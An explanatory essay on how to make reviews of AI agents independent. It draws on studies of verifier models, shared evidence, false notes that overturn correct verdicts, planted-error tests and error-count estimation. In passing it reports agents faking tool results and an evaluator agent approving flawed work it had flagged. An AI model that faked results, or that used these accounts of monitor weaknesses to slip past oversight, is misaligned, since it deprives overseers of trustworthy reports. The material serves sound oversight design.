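If each model family had trouble finding its own errors, GPT-OSS-120B's lead over Qwen3 should be largest on Qwen3's runs. With low effort it is. GPT-OSS-120B finds 1.5 times as many errors as Qwen3 on Qwen3's runs and 1.2 times as many on runs by its own family. With high effort, its lead is larger on its own family's runs, where it finds 1.9 times as many errors, compared with 1.5 times as many on Qwen3's.

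These counts therefore show no clear sign of a family blind spot, but they don't rule one out. People didn't check the unflagged steps for errors, so the data omit any error that every judge missed. This could happen if the agent and all the judges received the same false premise in their context.

### Changing the model or the evidence

The experiment closest to the refund example, in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), varies the reviewer's model and its source of evidence separately. It simulates agents that propose changes to computer systems. One task, updating a database's structure, requires someone's approval. If that person withdraws the approval but a stored copy of the records still shows it, the agent may propose an unsafe change.

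Two verifiers then check the proposal, and the change goes ahead only if both approve. The first verifier always reads a copy from the same source as the agent's information. The second uses either the same model or a different one, and reads either that copy or an independent one. The results cover 849 unsafe proposals.

| Second verifier | Unsafe proposals approved, shared source | Unsafe proposals approved, independent source |
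|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Using an independent source with the same model reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while using a different model with the same source reduced them by only 11.3. When the shared source was out of date and the independent one usually wasn't, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe changes if both read the shared source. The rate fell to 7.3% when one of them read the independent source.

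When the two models read the shared source, the first wrongly approved almost every unsafe change that the second did. The second model approved 63.6% of the unsafe changes when tested alone, and both models approved the same 62.9%. If their mistakes had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 48%.

The independent source made one verifier, working alone, both stricter and better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. With the shared source, it rejected 25.0% of unsafe changes and 12.1% of safe ones, a difference of 12.9 points. With the independent source, it rejected 62.7% and 26.5%, a difference of 36.2 points. Rejecting more changes of both kinds therefore explains only part of the drop in unsafe approvals.

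This is strong support for the claim about shared evidence within the simulation, but Zheng and colleagues found several limits:

- The new source has to be sound. When every source was out of date, two different models still approved 41.4% of unsafe changes, even with an independent source.
- The reviewer has to be able to use it. On questions about financial tables, one small model approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. The other model rejected every answer.
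- The result was weaker with a real database. Unsafe changes occurred in 9.3% of episodes with a shared source and 5.6% with an independent one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both verifiers had only about four billion parameters. A stronger model might notice more signs that a record is old, but the records may contain none. Zheng and colleagues also repeated the simulation, replacing the models with simple rules designed so that their own errors were independent. Two different sets of rules still approved 65.9% of unsafe changes when they shared a source and 22.8% when their sources were independent.

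Sion and April kept the written specification the same and changed who tested the software. They planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier that started in a fresh context detected more of the faults than the tests written by the agent that built the software. Using a verifier from another provider didn't increase detection further.

This also suggests that changing the model may matter less than other changes. But 46 faults is a small sample, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. The building agent had understood the specification correctly but hadn't tested some interactions. If the specification had been wrong, all the verifiers would have started from the same mistake.

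### Why sharing a scaffold may do little harm

The refund agent has to handle the customer, the order and the payment, while a reviewer can check one narrow point, such as whether there is evidence that the policy is current. The same model may therefore notice something as a reviewer that it overlooked as an agent. Khullar and colleagues found that models judging code in a fresh context would rate a random working solution above a random broken one about 99% of the time.

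A narrower task helps only if the reviewer has the information it needs. If its prompt states that every page in the index is current, it has little reason to check a page's date.

Hindsight can also expose an error that the agent couldn't have recognised at the time. Suppose the agent refunds the €80 and the warehouse then reports that the parcel was open. A reviewer that reads the whole trace sees this report, which the agent didn't have when it issued the refund. The judges in *Counsel* didn't have this advantage, because they received only the steps up to the one they were judging. Hindsight wouldn't have helped in the original run of order 4471, since no later observation contradicts the 2024 page.

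Finally, a reviewer needs to understand the agent's tools. If it knows that the refund tool pays out without checking the goods, it can look for a separate inspection. Otherwise, it might assume that the tool does the check, or raise a false alarm over a normal call. FutureSearch gives its reviewer access to the agent's code for this kind of reason.

This benefit comes mostly from knowing how the tools work. A reviewer can use the descriptions of the policy search and the order lookup without assuming that the search results are complete or that every order field is correct. Sharing documentation therefore seems less risky than sharing evidence, although a mistake in a tool's description could mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

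### A direct test of the scaffold claim

A direct test of the claim would keep the reviewer's model fixed and vary whether it uses the agent's scaffold. A brief search found no published experiment that does this, though one may exist. The evidence for the claim about whole scaffolds is therefore indirect. It is strongest for a shared source of information, which Zheng and colleagues varied separately, and much weaker for shared prompts, context handling and control loops.

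Changing the reviewer's scaffold isn't enough on its own. Lù and colleagues changed the judges' scaffold in AgentHorizon, but people had made the recordings, so neither scaffold could have caused the mistakes in them.

A proper test would use agents on at least two scaffolds and have a reviewer on each scaffold judge both sets of runs. All the agents and reviewers would use the same model. The miss rates might look like these invented ones:

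| Reviewer's scaffold | Errors missed, agent on scaffold A | Errors missed, agent on scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 40% |

The reviewers miss an average of 45% of errors when the scaffolds match and 27.5% when they don't, so sharing a scaffold raises the miss rate by 17.5 percentage points. The experiment needs all four combinations of agent and reviewer scaffold because one scaffold may simply be better for reviewing, or one agent's errors may be harder to find. Comparing only the two reviewers of agent A would give a difference of 25 points, which mixes the effect of sharing with scaffold B's overall advantage in reviewing.

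The people who label the errors would also need information from outside both scaffolds, such as the shop's current policies and the actual condition of the goods.

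## How to make a review more independent

A review is independent of an agent to the extent that the causes of the agent's errors don't also affect the review. A developer can make five changes, each of which removes a different shared cause.

| What changes | Shared cause it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Habits and gaps in knowledge of the agent's model | The same evidence and instructions, and mistakes that many models make |
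| Conversation | Leniency towards the model's own earlier output | The same model and the same evidence |
| Tools and data | A stale index or a faulty tool | The model's assumptions, and any fault in the new source |
| Information handed over | The agent's explanations and other reviewers' verdicts | Any fault in the evidence that the reviewer still receives |
| Who controls the review | The agent's or its developers' influence on the criteria and the choice of traces | Any fault in the evidence or the reviewer's model |

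For order 4471, the shop mainly needs the third change. An outside firm using a different model in a new conversation could still approve the refund if the only policy it could find was the 2024 page.

### Changing the model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten sets of conditions. In the main comparison, every reviewer started a new session and saw only the finished work.

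| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by Claude. But one GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two by Claude, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from the change of model. On the 29 pieces where both runs worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, was also a different model and did no better than Claude. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

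The results varied a lot between runs. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the table uses the best run. Even so, the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found slightly more errors than the best Claude pair (42.7%).

The experiment was reported in a single-author preprint, and part of its data is hard to check because Claude's reviews survive only as files that a Claude session transcribed, without the raw output. Song threw out one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The program that matched findings to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

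The reviewers also read finished work instead of traces, so they had no tool results to misread or outdated pages to trust. The experiment supports adding a capable second model when the errors are visible in the work itself, but we can infer little from it about errors that come from shared evidence.

### Starting a new conversation

Starting a new conversation made little difference in the same experiment. Claude's average F1 was 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the conversation that produced it and 28.6% in a new one, and the difference was not significant. The new conversation also hid the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Claude did significantly worse, at 21.7%, when asked to look again in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found a much larger effect on some judgements of a model's own actions, so the benefit of a new conversation probably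 depends on the task.

Anthropic describes a working system built on this kind of separation in an engineering account from March 2026. The author is Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs according to InfoQ (2026). He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. His system for building web applications therefore has three agents:

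- A planner expands a short request into a specification.
- A generator writes the application.
- An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and returns a list of faults.

The evaluator was too lenient even with the roles separated. In early runs it found real problems, then concluded that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

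The evaluator did find faults that the generator had left. In a music program, for example, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. A reviewer can find such faults by using the product. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator helped less in judging the music.

On a request to build a game maker, the full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but its game responded to the controls and the single agent's didn't. This doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the full system also had a planner and a much longer specification. With a newer model, Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably but still helped on harder ones.

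### What to hand over

A reviewer often receives someone's opinion along with the trace, such as a label from a cheaper first check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. Their judges could read the whole trace and inspect the finished work with tools. Each judge first reviewed a run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then reviewed the run three more times, again taking the majority verdict, with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

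The table counts only runs that the judge had originally got right, so every note in it was false.

| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four without a note and the least accurate when each correct verdict was contradicted by a false one. Sonnet's figure may overstate its accuracy, because Sonnet produced the runs in two of the five datasets and may have been biased towards them.

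Tools didn't prevent the problem. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and marked the run as failed. A panel of models classified about 70% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then gave it up. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

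The wording of the note affects how much it sways the judge. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts. In a test on Sonnet, the judge had to mark which kinds of error a trace contained. It marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked when a note asserted that the errors were present, compared with 22% to 24% when a note asked it to check for them. A shop that wants to pass on a suspicion should therefore ask "did anyone inspect the goods?" without adding "an expert found that nobody did".

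Telling the judge to ignore earlier opinions makes it less likely to be misled by a false note, but also less likely to be corrected by a true one. With a one-line warning, false notes overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, down from 18%, and true notes corrected 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a useful new check, so some of the lost corrections matter. One way to keep both benefits would be to collect the judge's verdict before showing it the note, then have a person look at any verdict that changes. Brown and colleagues did not test this.

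Telling a reviewer how many errors to expect can bias the review. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models on proofreading. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4 the number of errors in a passage, its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, was better at finding the errors when the prompt included a number, even a wrong one. The paper recommends leaving the expected count out by default.

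Withholding evidence along with the opinions would be a mistake. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took cases that seven models had judged correctly from full traces, hid part of each trace, and asked the models to judge again.

| What the reviewer could no longer see | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Separate tool calls, now shown as one larger action | 31.0% |
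| A sub-agent's work, apart from the result it returned | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

A lost verdict was either wrong or missing. Reviewers that had to cite evidence gave no verdict more often, which is better than giving a wrong one because a person can then take over. Restoring the hidden parts recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, though asking again would have recovered some of them anyway.

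For order 4471, the reviewer should therefore get the customer's request, all five calls with their full results, and the tool descriptions. It doesn't need the agent's claim about "the policy in force" until it has reached its own verdict.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

Some errors are detectable from the trace alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate reviewer with the same trace could in principle have caught these errors. However, Claude did the annotation, and nobody tested whether a reviewer would notice the evidence. In the other 28% of runs, the reviewer would probably have needed another source.

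A program can compare the trace with something outside it in three ways.

**Rerunning a call.** The program repeats a tool call and compares the result with the one in the trace. This can expose a temporary fault or a result that the agent faked, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. It doesn't expose a persistent fault in the tool, so repeating the policy search for order 4471 would return the 2024 page again. The program should repeat only calls that read information, never a refund request. A different result doesn't prove an error, because the order may have changed since the first call.

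**Comparing with a trusted record.** The program looks up the fact in a source that the agent didn't use, such as the policy team's list of current policies or the bank's record of payments. This check doesn't rely on the shared index, so it would reveal that the 2024 page was out of date. The source's data has to come from somewhere other than that index. If the shop built its list every night from the same index, both would contain the old policy.

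A program can apply a fixed rule, such as blocking a refund unless the warehouse has recorded an inspection. A confident explanation or a false note doesn't change the result. But somebody has to write the rule from the current policy, and the rule covers only the faults that person foresaw.

*AgentLens* (2026) combines such checks with model reviews of coding agents. Its programs run tests, search for text patterns and confirm that the agent changed the right files. An agent's run must pass every check to pass this part of the review.

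Simple programs can also find faults that people overlook. Wang and colleagues searched the text of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, the human annotators had blamed a different agent.

A team still has to decide which rules a program can check and which need judgement, and it shouldn't leave that decision to a model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models tend to overstate what a verifier can check. Its evidence on agents comes from 73 rules for a single credit agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper proposes running each suggested check to see whether it works. The shop could test a check for the inspection rule on old refunds where it knows whether the goods were opened.

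### Who controls the review

The people who build an agent may also choose which traces the reviewer sees, what counts as a fault and what happens after a bad verdict. Outside reviewers remove some of that influence only if they can make these choices themselves. The METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident, for example, still depended on OpenAI for the traces and the model that read them.

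An agent can have the same kind of influence. In Anthropic's first version, the generator proposed how the evaluator should test each part of the application, and the two negotiated until they agreed. This gave the evaluator precise criteria (27 for the level editor alone). But if neither agent thinks of a requirement, the work can pass without meeting it. A refund agent that helped write its own test might leave the inspection out of the test for the same reason it skipped one. A person who knows the current policy could write the criteria instead, without seeing the agent's proposal.

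### Planting errors to find a blind spot

To test whether these changes help, a team can plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. It should pair each faulty run with a clean one, as Mohammadi did, so that a reviewer who flags everything doesn't score well.

To test whether the reviewer would notice a superseded policy, the shop should plant the old page in a test copy of the index and have both the agent and the reviewer search that copy. If the shop edits only the trace, the reviewer may search the live index, find the current policy and catch the error easily. In a real failure, the reviewer's search would return the old page too.

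With invented figures for two kinds of planted error, the result could look like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount in the refund request | 40 | 36 |
| Superseded page in the shared index | 40 | 8 |

The reviewer catches 55% of all the errors, but only 20% (8 of 40) of those with a shared cause. If it catches 35 of those 40 after the shop gives it the policy team's list, the shop has good evidence that the index was the problem.

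Planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of. If the agent's own model writes them, as Claude did in Song's experiment, they may not include errors that the model has trouble recognising.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

A shop can also estimate how many real errors remain without planting any. The mathematician George Pólya suggested a method for proofreaders in the 1970s, and Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives a proof of when it works. Let e be the unknown number of errors. One reviewer finds a share p of them and the other a share q. If they work independently, then:

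- found by the first: a ≈ p × e
- found by the second: b ≈ q × e
- found by both: c ≈ p × q × e

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes p and q:

e ≈ a × b / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a month of refunds, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same.

- estimated total: 30 × 24 / 18 = 40
- found by at least one reviewer: 30 + 24 − 18 = 36
- estimated unseen: 40 − 36 = 4

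The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, the 24 it found imply a total of 40.

Klazar shows that the estimate becomes reliable when there are many errors. With so few here, chance affects the estimate. If the reviewers had shared 16 errors instead of 18, the estimated total would be 45, with 7 unseen.

Shared blind spots cause a larger problem. Suppose another 20 refunds were wrong because of the 2024 page, and both reviewers relied on that page. Neither finds any of the 20, so a, b and c stay the same. The estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60, so 24 errors are unseen instead of 4.

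The estimate is also too low when the reviewers miss only some of the same errors. Song's figures can be used to check this, because the number of planted errors is known. Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and they had 35 in common.

| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All planted errors | 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 | 150 |
| Errors that both missed | 102 − 85 = 17 | 65 |

The two reviewers had 35 errors in common, but would have had about 24 if they had been independent. The extra overlap made the formula overstate the share of all errors that each had found. This can happen even if the models have no gap in common, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to notice.

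Other mistakes push the estimate up. If each reviewer in the first example had also raised six different false alarms, the formula would give 36 × 30 / 18 = 60. Reviewers who specialise, one in policies and the other in payments, will find few of the same errors, which also makes the estimate too high. A person should therefore confirm each error before counting it, and both reviewers should look for the same kinds of error. With those precautions, the estimate of four unseen errors is best read as a minimum.

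### Cost and knowledge of the tools

A second review is more useful when it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. In the earlier example with 50 errors, the first reviewer missed 25. A second reviewer built from the same parts would catch about 3 of those, while an independent one that missed 20% of errors, whatever their cause, would catch 20. Even at three times the price, the independent reviewer would cost less per error caught.

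A separate reviewer may also know less about how the agent works. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other companies raised 1,995 false alarms. A keyword search linked 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of those the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. On the Python modules, 46.9% of Claude's findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials, so unfamiliarity isn't always a disadvantage.

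If a reviewer that doesn't know the refund tool wrongly flags another 2% of 10,000 refunds, people have to read 200 more traces, which takes about 83 hours at 25 minutes each. Giving the reviewer the tool descriptions should prevent many of these false alarms without showing it the agent's conclusions.

The shop doesn't need full separation for every refund. A program could check each one against the policy team's list and the warehouse records, and a second model could review a sample of refunds and any large payments.
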